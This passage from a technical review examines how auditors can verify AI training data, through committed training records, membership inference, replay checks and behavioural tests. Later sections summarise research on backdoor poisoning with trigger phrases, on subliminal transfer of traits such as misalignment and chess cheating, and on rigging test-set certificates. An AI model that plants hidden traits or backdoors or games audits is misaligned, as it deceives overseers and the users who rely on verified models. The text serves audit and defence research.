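The device on the network is there because the developer makes all the other commitments. Peigné and colleagues warn that, without an independent record, a developer could commit to a consistent computation that never took place. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also makes network taps the default source of evidence, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback once they have matured.

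The estimated 2–10% overhead is for a model the size of Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights), and most of it comes from making the arithmetic repeatable. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge training was about 500,000 times the original computation. Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months, but list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which computes the gradients, in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model with at least a million weights. Nobody has done this, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign.

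Hardware faults are another problem. Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and no test can yet reliably tell them from deliberate changes. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Because of these gaps, the word "possible" in the paper's title is a prediction that has yet to be confirmed.

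### What a missing hash excludes

A sealed record can support an exclusion claim without revealing the training text. In Training Witnesses, the prover records a hash for every window of L consecutive tokens in a batch. Someone who wants to know whether the developer used a certain text can hash its windows and look for those values in the record. If the tokens in a window have the numbers t₁ to t_L, the hash is the remainder of

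t₁a^(L−1) + t₂a^(L−2) + … + t_L

after division by a large prime number p, where a is a fixed number. For a small example, take L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97. The tokens 4, 8, 2 give 482, which leaves the remainder 94. If an editor replaces the middle word with a synonym whose number is 9, the sum is 492 and the remainder is 7. Nothing about 94 and 7 indicates that the two phrases mean the same.

Identical windows of tokens always have the same hash, so if a window's hash is missing from a complete and genuine record, the developer did not train on that exact window. A match is slightly weaker evidence that it did, because two different windows can share a hash, although this is rare when p is large.

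The proof of absence covers only exact token matches. With L = 64, a copy with every 64th token changed has no matching windows. A paraphrase or translation may also have none. A search can miss even an exact copy if the searcher splits the text into tokens differently.

Ruling out paraphrases requires examining the meaning of the text. Peigné and colleagues suggest that the developer run a public classifier on a random sample of the committed data and prove the result in zero knowledge. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a sample of about 23,000 documents is enough to show with 99% confidence that the share of flagged documents in the full dataset is at most one percentage point above the sample's share. If the classifier is accurate, this could support a claim that the dataset contains little exploit code, but it is of no use for finding one paraphrased novel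 among a billion documents.

### Gaps outside a sealed record

The record begins with the starting weights, and their hash does not show where they came from. The auditor can require a public seed for random starting weights and, as in proof-of-learning, a record of any earlier run. Liu and Sharma leave the origin of the starting weights open so that their system can also cover fine-tuning. They assume that a developer can't hide large amounts of undeclared information in weights that the verifier can inspect.

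An auditor who has the delivered weights can compare them with the final checkpoint in the training record to detect changes made after the record ends. If the developer offers the model only through an online service, a zero-knowledge proof of inference could replace this comparison by showing that a committed model produced a particular output. The auditor would have to request such proofs for ordinary, unannounced queries, because otherwise the developer could use the recorded model during the audit and a different one the rest of the time.

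In reinforcement learning, a model generates texts for its own training, called rollouts. A record can fix the wording of the rollouts without showing that the declared model wrote them, since another model or a person could have supplied them. Peigné and colleagues propose that the developer also commit to the random seeds used to generate the rollouts, so that the declared model must reproduce them exactly. If a second model scores the rollouts, its training needs a record too. They recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can do the scoring.

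A commitment also doesn't establish where the data came from. A document has the same hash whether its author licensed it, a program copied it from a website, or another model wrote it after training on a forbidden source. Xu and colleagues describe a related limit of their hash-based records, which protect the integrity of what someone recorded but don't prove that the underlying computation was correct.

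Signed statements can add some evidence about the data's origin. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign claims about a model's data, code and software environment and bind them to the model's hash. An automated gate would then admit, quarantine or block the model depending on the evidence. It is a position paper and doesn't yet report results. A signature identifies who made a claim and prevents anyone from attaching it to a different model, but a developer can still sign a false claim. To check a claim, an auditor needs evidence from outside the training run, such as licences, download records or the cooperation of the data's supplier.

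## Statistics: inferring training data from the finished model

People who suspect a developer of using their data usually have access to the finished model but not the training log. They can still look for statistical traces of the data in the model's predictions. These tests also give an auditor who has the log a separate source of evidence, and can detect data the developer did not declare.

### Membership inference

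Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on classifiers trained by commercial services of Google and Amazon. They trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training examples from its predictions on new ones. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where just learning that someone is in the data can breach their privacy.

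For a language model, the auditor computes a score for the disputed text. The simplest score is the loss, which tends to be lower on text that the model has trained on. Another, called Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens, because a model that predicts even an unusual name well may have seen it before. The auditor flags the text if its score passes a threshold. If T(f, x) is the score of the text x under the model f, the false-positive rate is

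P( T(f, x) passes the threshold | f was trained without x )

The detection rate is the same probability for models trained with x.

A low loss on a text is weak evidence by itself that a model was trained on it, because models also predict clichés and standard legal wording well in documents they were not trained on. The auditor therefore needs to compare the disputed text with similar texts that the developer certainly did not use. If 1% of those texts pass the threshold, the true false-positive rate may still differ from 1%.

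### Why the false-positive rate is usually unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this conclusion is unsound. The false-positive rate is how often the test would flag a particular text across the many models that could result from training without it, but the comparison group only shows how often the test flags other texts on one model. Suppose that, when the developer leaves out a text x, chance variation in training gives x a loss of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, while every other unseen text has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would flag nothing in the comparison group, but it would wrongly flag x in half of all training runs. Detecting this would require retraining the model many times without x. A claimant doesn't have the rest of the training data, and retraining a large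 model even once is prohibitively expensive.

Finding suitable comparison texts is also difficult. Researchers often use articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. Newer articles mention newer events, so they may be harder for a model to predict than older ones, whether or not it trained on the older ones. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference, but the test then covers only a few weeks of material and would not detect that a developer had copied the website a year earlier.

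Another proposal is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still predict the text better with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne".

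Close copies cause similar errors. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unused examples that resemble a training example. A developer in court could use this to discredit an auditor's evidence. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive score is evidence of exposure to a family of similar texts, not to one exact record. Such tests are therefore poorly suited to checking a claim that exact bytes were excluded from training, but more useful when the claim also covers near-copies and derived text.

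### Evidence with a known error rate

Investigators can know the false-positive rate if someone made a random choice before training. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article and later compares the model's loss on the real number with its loss on other possible numbers. If the developer did not train on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. The chance that it ranks among the best k of N candidates is therefore at most k/N, or 0.1% for first place among 1,000. This calculation requires no knowledge of the other training data, but the number must not spread to other pages, so it should be meaningless and hidden from readers.

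Watermarks use a similar idea. The author slightly favours certain words according to a secret random key, then tests whether the model favours them too. Zhang and colleagues cite work that could detect this when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that, in simulations that did not involve trained language models, a positive result for inserted markers can be 73 times as likely when the developer used the data as when it did not.

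Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim extracts as evidence of training, because a model given a short prompt is unlikely to produce several distinctive sentences from a text by chance. They estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. But Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model can complete a text without having trained on an exact copy of it.

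### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines the scores of many documents to test whether a developer trained on a collection. Suppose that training on a document raises its score by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. That is far too little to show whether any one document was used, but with about 270 suspected documents and 270 documents known not to be in the training data, the difference between the two groups' average scores is typically significant at the 1% level.

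*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many recordings such a test needs. For three of the four models, tests of single recordings were close to guessing, but 300 to 900 recordings gave a significant result. For the fourth, which had trained on only 46,000 clips, 20 recordings were enough. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, found that a few dozen documents could support a claim about a whole corpus, but the evidence for a single long document was much weaker.

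Testing more documents does not correct a bad comparison group. If the suspected documents are easier to predict by a fifth of a standard deviation, the same 270 will give a significant result even if the model was never trained on them, and adding more will make the wrong answer look more certain. This is an identification problem, as with Molinari's missing survey respondents.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, state the condition that the comparison group must meet. The scores of the known non-members and of any suspected documents that the developer did not use must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability distribution. If n known non-members are available and r of them score at least as high as the suspected document, its p-value is

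p = (1 + r) / (n + 1)

If exchangeability holds, a document that was not used in training has at most a 1% chance of receiving a p-value of 0.01 or less. If the real distribution of scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ in the probability of any event, the false-positive rate rises by at most δ. A δ of 0.05 could therefore raise a 1% false-positive rate to 6%.

To score a long document, Niu and colleagues divide it into passages and combine several scores for each. They compare each passage with passages from documents known to be outside the training data to get a p-value, and average cot(πp) over the document. A passage with p = 0.5 contributes 0 to the sum and one with p = 0.001 contributes 318, so one strongly memorized passage can stand out among several that the model did not retain. The table shows the results for individual documents.

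| Documents and model | Training stage | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, Pythia (6.9 billion weights) | Pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic web text, Pythia (2.8 billion weights) | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions and answers, Llama (3 billion weights) | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 82.1% |

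When half the papers in a collection were training data, the collection test detected a difference about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. But the method could identify fewer than 10% of the papers used while keeping the expected share of false identifications at or below 10%. An auditor may therefore be confident that a developer used a publisher's papers without being able to identify most of them.

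These experiments had reliable non-members because the researchers knew which documents the training had left out. For real disputes, Niu and colleagues suggest using texts written after the model's release as non-members, which brings back the problem of newer articles. In their medical test, a comparison group with too many long answers pushed the share of false accusations above the 10% limit in some collections. Their theorem is sound, but it doesn't resolve Zhang and colleagues' objection unless the claimant can justify exchangeability.

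### Why a negative result does not establish exclusion

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used a certain paper, and applies the test of Niu and colleagues, which has a detection rate of 15.6% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 1,000 such cases, the developer used 500 of the papers, and the test misses 422 of them. It clears 495 of the 500 unused papers. The developer used the paper in 422 of the 917 negative results, so a negative result lowers the auditor's estimate only from 50% to 46%.

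A positive result is much more informative. It occurs for 78 used and 5 unused papers, so it raises the estimate to 94%. A negative result would lower the estimate from 50% to 1% only if the detection rate were 99%. Even the medical test, with a detection rate of 53.5%, would lower it only to 32%.

A negative result for a collection can rule out heavy use, since the test of 100 papers always detected a difference when half were training data. But a claim that a collection was excluded usually means that the developer used none of it. When 10% of a collection of synthetic texts were training data, the collection test detected this at most 26.2% of the time. At that detection rate and a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result would lower a 50% suspicion of such use only to 44%. Proboszcz and colleagues therefore treat a negative result as inconclusive.

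### Dataset fingerprints and mixture proportions

An auditor with access to the weights can look for patterns that belong to a dataset as a whole. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that learn incidental associations between words and classes. For example, a classifier trained to guess a writer's native language might associate the name of a city with one language. The method measures how closely the model's internal representation of each keyword aligns with each class, then correlates these measurements with those from a model trained only on the suspected dataset.

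In a controlled comparison of models trained with and without each dataset, the lists matched every change to the right dataset. In a more realistic test, the method performed best on average of the five compared, across tasks on native language, emotion and medical text. Its advantage over the others was largest, more than 60% in one case, when the datasets had clearly different associations. But each task involved only a few candidate datasets. A dataset outside that group with similar associations could affect the model in a similar way, and the experiments don't show how often that would happen.

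Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the proportions of different kinds of data used in fine-tuning. Their method needs the weights before and after fine-tuning and some sample texts of each kind:

1. It creates 15 intermediate models by blending the two sets of weights.
2. At each one, it computes how strongly a training step on each sample would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model.
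3. It averages these values for each kind of text and converts the averages into proportions, in the best version with a small network trained on mixtures whose proportions are known.

They tested 40 mixtures for each of four datasets, treating classes such as news topics as kinds of data. The table gives the average error in each estimated share.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |
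| Membership inference on single examples | 6.3 points | 14.1 points |
| WARP, best version | 4.6 points | 10.4 points |

WARP had the lowest average error, but membership inference did better in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Estimates this rough could show that a developer who declared 50% medical text had used only 10%, but they could not reveal a small undeclared source. The estimated shares always add up to 100% across the kinds of text the auditor listed, so data of an unlisted kind would distort those shares instead of appearing as a separate one.

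### Training order as evidence against a record

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test measures how a model's predictions correlate with the order of its training data. It offers firmer evidence because developers usually shuffle that order at random. If the model has no connection to the recorded run, the true order is no more likely than a random reordering to give the highest correlation, so it has a 0.1% chance of beating 999 reorderings. They measured small correlations, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with a million text samples even a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero.

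The test also revealed an apparent error in a published record. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the Pile dataset with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was trained on the original version instead. It would have been hard to tell the two versions apart with an ordinary membership test, because they share most of their documents.

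A developer who wants to keep most of its data secret can disclose the order of a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. But agreement with the declared order doesn't rule out undeclared data, because documents inserted between the declared ones would leave their relative order unchanged.

### When a test and a log disagree

Suppose a membership test flags a novel, but no batch in the log contains it. The test may have given a false positive, or the model may have learned from reviews and quotations that the log does list. The auditor can check for the second by searching the logged batches for related text. If such text explains the result, the result doesn't contradict the log, because the test can respond to material similar to the novel. If neither explanation holds, the developer may have trained on the novel outside the logged steps or logged substitute batches in place of the ones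 that contained it.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) argue in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* that substitution lets a developer rebut almost any positive membership test. The developer presents a log in which training without the disputed example produces nearly the same model. Kong and colleagues call this log a proof of repudiation, and count it as valid if membership tests give the same answers for the original model and the one recomputed from the log. They produced valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% in CIFAR-10.

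They also prove that repudiation can fail for unusual examples. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error. A set of patient records might include only one with a non-zero entry for a rare diagnosis. With one record per batch, no other record in the set can reproduce that record's gradient, because the others all leave the weight for that diagnosis unchanged.

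Kong and colleagues reason that an accuser must prove the data were used, so a developer can create reasonable doubt by showing that the model could feasibly have arisen without them. Like the deniability that Thudi and colleagues describe, this argument doesn't help a developer who has to prove that the data were not used.

Their standard of validity is also weaker than a replay check, because two models can give the same membership results even when their weights differ by far more than rounding error. Suliman and colleagues tested Kong's method, among others. A careful replay usually exposes its substitutes, but can miss them when only one example in a batch has changed. Kong and colleagues note that their altered dataset is smaller than the real one, so anyone who knows the original size can reject it. Committing to the dataset before training would fix that size.

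### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The auditor can combine a positive test with a passed replay by multiplying odds. The test on scientific papers is 15.6 times as likely to flag a used paper as an unused one. A passed replay multiplies the odds by the chance that a false log would pass, divided by the chance that an honest one would. The table assumes that an honest log always passes, that the errors of the test and the replay are independent, and that the paper could have entered training at only one logged step.

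| Evidence so far | Probability that the developer used the paper |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Positive membership test | 94% |
| Positive test, and a passed replay of a random 1% of steps | 94% |
| Positive test, and a passed full replay that would catch 99% of substitutions | 13% |

A brief spot check should therefore barely change the auditor's view of a single document, but a full and precise replay can outweigh a positive test.

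A log can also make the membership test more reliable. If a public random seed selects the validation set after the developer has committed to the dataset, the validation examples are a random sample of the same data. They provide the comparison group that outsiders lack, at least for testing whether the developer used the declared data. The log also contains the data and settings needed to retrain without a disputed text, and an auditor can repeat a short stretch of training this way with a fraction of the compute of a full run.

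Knowing which text is disputed might make the replay more sensitive. Suppose rounding errors are independent across a model's n weights and have a total length of ε. Their component in any one direction is then about ε/√n, which for LeNet's 61,706 weights is 248 times smaller than the total. Replacing a text usually leaves a discrepancy along that text's gradient, so an auditor who measured only this direction might notice a substitution too small to stand out in the total distance. Suliman and colleagues measured total distances, and real rounding errors may not be independent, so the gain in practice is unknown.

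The membership test is most useful where the log has no entries. Suppose every logged step replays exactly, but a random number hidden in a disputed article ranks first among a million alternatives. Chance and ordinary similarity are unlikely to explain that ranking, and the exact replay leaves little room for substituted data. The auditor should look for training before the first checkpoint or after the last one, and for other pages in the logged data that copied the article and its hidden number.

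## Experiments: does the data show what the model learned to do?

Suppose the log has passed every check so far, so each batch in it is real and nothing is missing before the first checkpoint or after the last. The auditor can now read everything the model trained on. Whether that data supports a capability claim such as "We did not train the model to write exploits" depends on which of at least three meanings the developer intends.

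The claim that a model was not trained to write exploits can mean that the developer used no data about exploits, which is an exclusion claim defined by subject, or that the developer did not aim to give the model this ability. A log contains some evidence of aims, such as a set of exploit-writing exercises, but a model can also learn to write exploits from ordinary programming text, whether or not the developer wanted it to. To learn what the developer intended, the auditor would need planning documents and the results of tests the developer ran during development.

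Most people who ask for such a claim probably want assurance that the model cannot write exploits. In principle, a log that ends with the final weights settles this, because every history in the identified set ends with the same weights and so with the same abilities. But nobody can read an ability off the weights, or reliably predict it from a list of documents. More evidence about the run would not help, because we lack an understanding of how training turns data into behaviour.

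*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recounts that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French even though it was trained on English documents, a few of which quoted short stretches of French. An auditor who sorted the documents by language would have found no French ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers told GPT-4.1, the teacher, to have a favourite animal or tree, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a student, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers alone. The student named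 the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Computer code also transmitted the preference. When the teacher was misaligned, its student gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize it: under suitable conditions, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A single small step shows why. Let w₀ be the shared starting weights and w₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it has learned the trait. For some input, let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's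 by about JΔ. If the student takes one step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, and

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step, Δ points directly downhill on the loss for that trait, so the student's step also lowers that loss or, to first order, leaves it unchanged.

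For example, suppose a teacher and a student both output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and start with both weights at 0. Training on the input (1, 1) moves the teacher's weights to (1, 1). The student trains only on the input (1, −0.5), for which the teacher outputs 0.5. With η = 0.1, one step moves the student's weights to (0.05, −0.025). Its output for (1, 1), an input it never trained on, rises from 0 to 0.025, towards the teacher's 2.

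The theorem guarantees the direction in which the student moves, but not how far it moves. On the input (1, −1), for example, the teacher and the student both output 0, so the student learns nothing. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, because the same change Δ can then have a different effect on the student, or none.

### Whether an auditor could see the signal

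A person reading the numbers would probably not notice anything. Scientific American quotes Cloud as saying that even the model that generated them can't match numbers to traits better than chance. In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the researchers had not removed every meaningful reference to the traits. The researchers acknowledge the possibility but maintain that the effect occurs without such references.

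In an independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish sequences from a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary sequences. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is too close to chance to judge a single sequence. But if the test used 10,000 sequences of each kind, that score would be about seven standard errors above chance, so a trace may be detectable across many sequences.

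Tang and colleagues found one such trace in how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences. They replaced every number in a set of ordinary sequences with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. These artificial sequences kept 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. An auditor could look for skewed frequencies, but would need comparison data from the same model without the trait, and could not identify the trait from the skew alone.

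Ordinary prose can also pass a teacher model's traits to a student. The number sequences in the *Nature* paper are unusual training data, but many developers train on existing text that a model has rewritten. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases written by a teacher with a preference for dolphins. Training on them raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A filter for praise of dolphins would miss both kinds of text.

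### From favourite animals to skills

A favourite animal is a simple trait, which a one-line instruction can also produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits. In one experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could have learned from the web. The researchers then removed all digits and all task-related words from the teacher's word lists and its answers to general instructions, and trained the student on the resulting text.

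| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (share of variation explained) | Word lists, general answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for the best linear formula |
| Counting letters | General answers | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name | Numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with a man's name |
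| Cheating in a chess game | Numbers | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The students fell well short of their teachers, and the results depended on the set-up. For the random network, the student had to learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words. A student that saw only the words the teacher chose learned to answer in the right format but explained none of the variation. Letter counting, however, transferred to students that saw only the chosen words.

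For an audit, this means the text in a batch may not be all of the training data. If the developer trained on a teacher's probabilities, the log has to include them. It also has to record which words counted towards the loss. In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, with no teacher. They changed which animal a model named as its favourite by leaving selected numbers out of the loss.

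### How far the effect reaches

The strength of the effect varies with the model and the preference being passed on. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen, a Chinese model, but found it weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. In Qwen, training on number sequences from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the rate at which the student named him from about 0.06% to about 78%. But students trained on number sequences from teachers that favoured elephants or dogs named those animals less often than the control did.

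*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. In their tests, the effect was strongest for add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. At one setting, 50.4% of a student model's answers named wolves when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but 12.9% did when the test had no such instruction. Tang and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA because they observed transfer in a Pythia model while training all its weights with plain gradient descent.

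Studies also disagree on whether a trait can pass between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on a Qwen teacher's answers, and its letter-counting score stayed at 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for the control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that training a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a favourite animal did not make the student name that animal more often. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, with a median rise of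 0.8 points.

The risk is therefore greatest when a developer trains a model on text from a closely related model. A log shows the text but may not show what generated it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where text comes from and testing the model that generated it. An auditor could do both if the developer keeps that model and records which documents it produced.

### A few documents among millions

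Even when the data openly show a behaviour, an auditor may never find it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data that were meant to plant a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

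That model trained on about 260 billion tokens. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and the 250 poisoned ones are roughly one in a million. An auditor who picks documents at random would have to read about 3.1 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. The sample of 23,000 that was enough to estimate a dataset's share of exploit code would have only about a 2% chance of including one. A program can scan the whole dataset, but if it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, the 250 poisoned documents will be mixed in with 260,000 false alarms.

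Gibberish is easy to search for, and an auditor who knows the trigger phrase can find the documents at once. Finding them is hard when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The developer may not know either, since anyone who can edit a web page might have written the documents. The developer could then truthfully say it did not aim for the behaviour, even though the model has it. The experiments do not show whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in one set of tests, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows.

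Inspecting or testing the suspicious part of a dataset on its own can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a German-speaking teacher model write 5,000 number sequences in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary sequences written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training on the 5,000 sequences alone did not have this effect.

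Their explanation is a simple regression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts German from 3a + b, where a and b are the weights on the number task and the name, and the task registers three times as strongly. In the 5,000 sequences the two always occur together, so training only requires that 3a + b = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the name has little effect outside the task. The ordinary sequences contain the task without the German teacher, which forces a towards 0 and b towards 1, so that the name alone is enough to trigger German.

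The order in which a developer presents examples can also have effects that can't be seen in any single example. Examples built by gradient-based optimization can have such effects too. According to work that Souly and colleagues cite, they can teach a model a response that appears nowhere in its training data.

### Leaving knowledge out

Training data can still be useful evidence of ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. A first filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back into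 the data. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. If the knowledge had only been suppressed, a little fine-tuning should have brought it back, so this is good evidence that the knowledge was absent.

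Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared dropping whole documents from the training data with hiding individual words. The second method also catches medical sentences in otherwise unrelated texts. The largest model trained with words hidden scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its results in biology and other subjects held up. Training on unfiltered data would have needed only about 1/7,000 of that model's computation to predict medical text equally well. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

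A log that shows thorough filtering supports the claim that a model lacks a body of specialized knowledge, but the claim needs a condition about what information the user can supply. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. None of the safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

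The evidence is also limited to facts, which a model can hardly know without reading them. Skills such as programming draw on so much ordinary text that a developer could not filter it all out, and a tendency to deceive need not depend on any particular document. Frontier models are much larger than those in either experiment and may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from related science. In both experiments, the researchers knew the filter had worked because they tested the models.

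### Certificates that do not carry over to new data

A model can pass a test and still perform badly on new data, even when a cryptographic proof shows that the training and the test score are genuine. Suppose a developer proves in zero knowledge that it trained a model correctly on committed data, and that the model is more than 99% accurate on an auditor's test set. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, produced models for which such a certificate would be true, but which scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source. Every training step followed the declared procedure, but the developer knew the test set in advance and chose the training data accordingly.

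Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data often found nothing wrong. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, often because the scheme allows a public test set or does not specify when the developer sees it. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. The underlying problem is general, though, because a model's score on test questions known in advance is weak evidence of how it will do on others.

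Their remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data:

1. The developer commits to the finished model.
2. Only then does the auditor draw n fresh test examples at random.
3. The developer proves how well the committed model does on them.

Let t be the highest error rate that the auditor wants to allow and δ a margin for sampling error. The auditor accepts if the measured error rate is at most t + δ. The chance of rejecting a model whose true error rate is at most t, or of accepting one whose true rate is above t + 2δ, is then at most

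2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. If t is 5%, the auditor accepts measured rates up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is no more than 9%. Halving δ takes four times as many examples. An auditor who reuses the examples for a later model loses the guarantee.

In these schemes the training data are secret. An auditor who can read the log can also search the batches for the test examples themselves.

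### Which claims need tests as well as a log

| Claim | What a true and complete log contributes | Need for behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used no data about the subject | Settles the matter, apart from borderline texts | None |
| The developer did not aim at the ability | Partial evidence | Tests can't reveal intentions; internal records might |
| The model lacks a body of specialized knowledge | Strong support if the filtering was thorough | Yes, including after fine-tuning and with reference material in the prompt |
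| The model lacks a general skill | Little | Yes |
| The model lacks a harmful tendency | Little, though the origin of generated text matters | Yes, and a pass is weaker evidence |
| The model is accurate on a certain kind of task | Almost nothing | Yes, on fresh data |

Any claim about what the model will or won't do therefore needs behavioural tests. A single clear success can show that the model has an ability, but failures can show that it lacks one only within limits. If a model fails every one of 300 randomly chosen tasks, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would succeed at fewer than 1% of tasks of that kind when prompted in that way. Someone with a better prompt or a fine-tuned copy may get better results.

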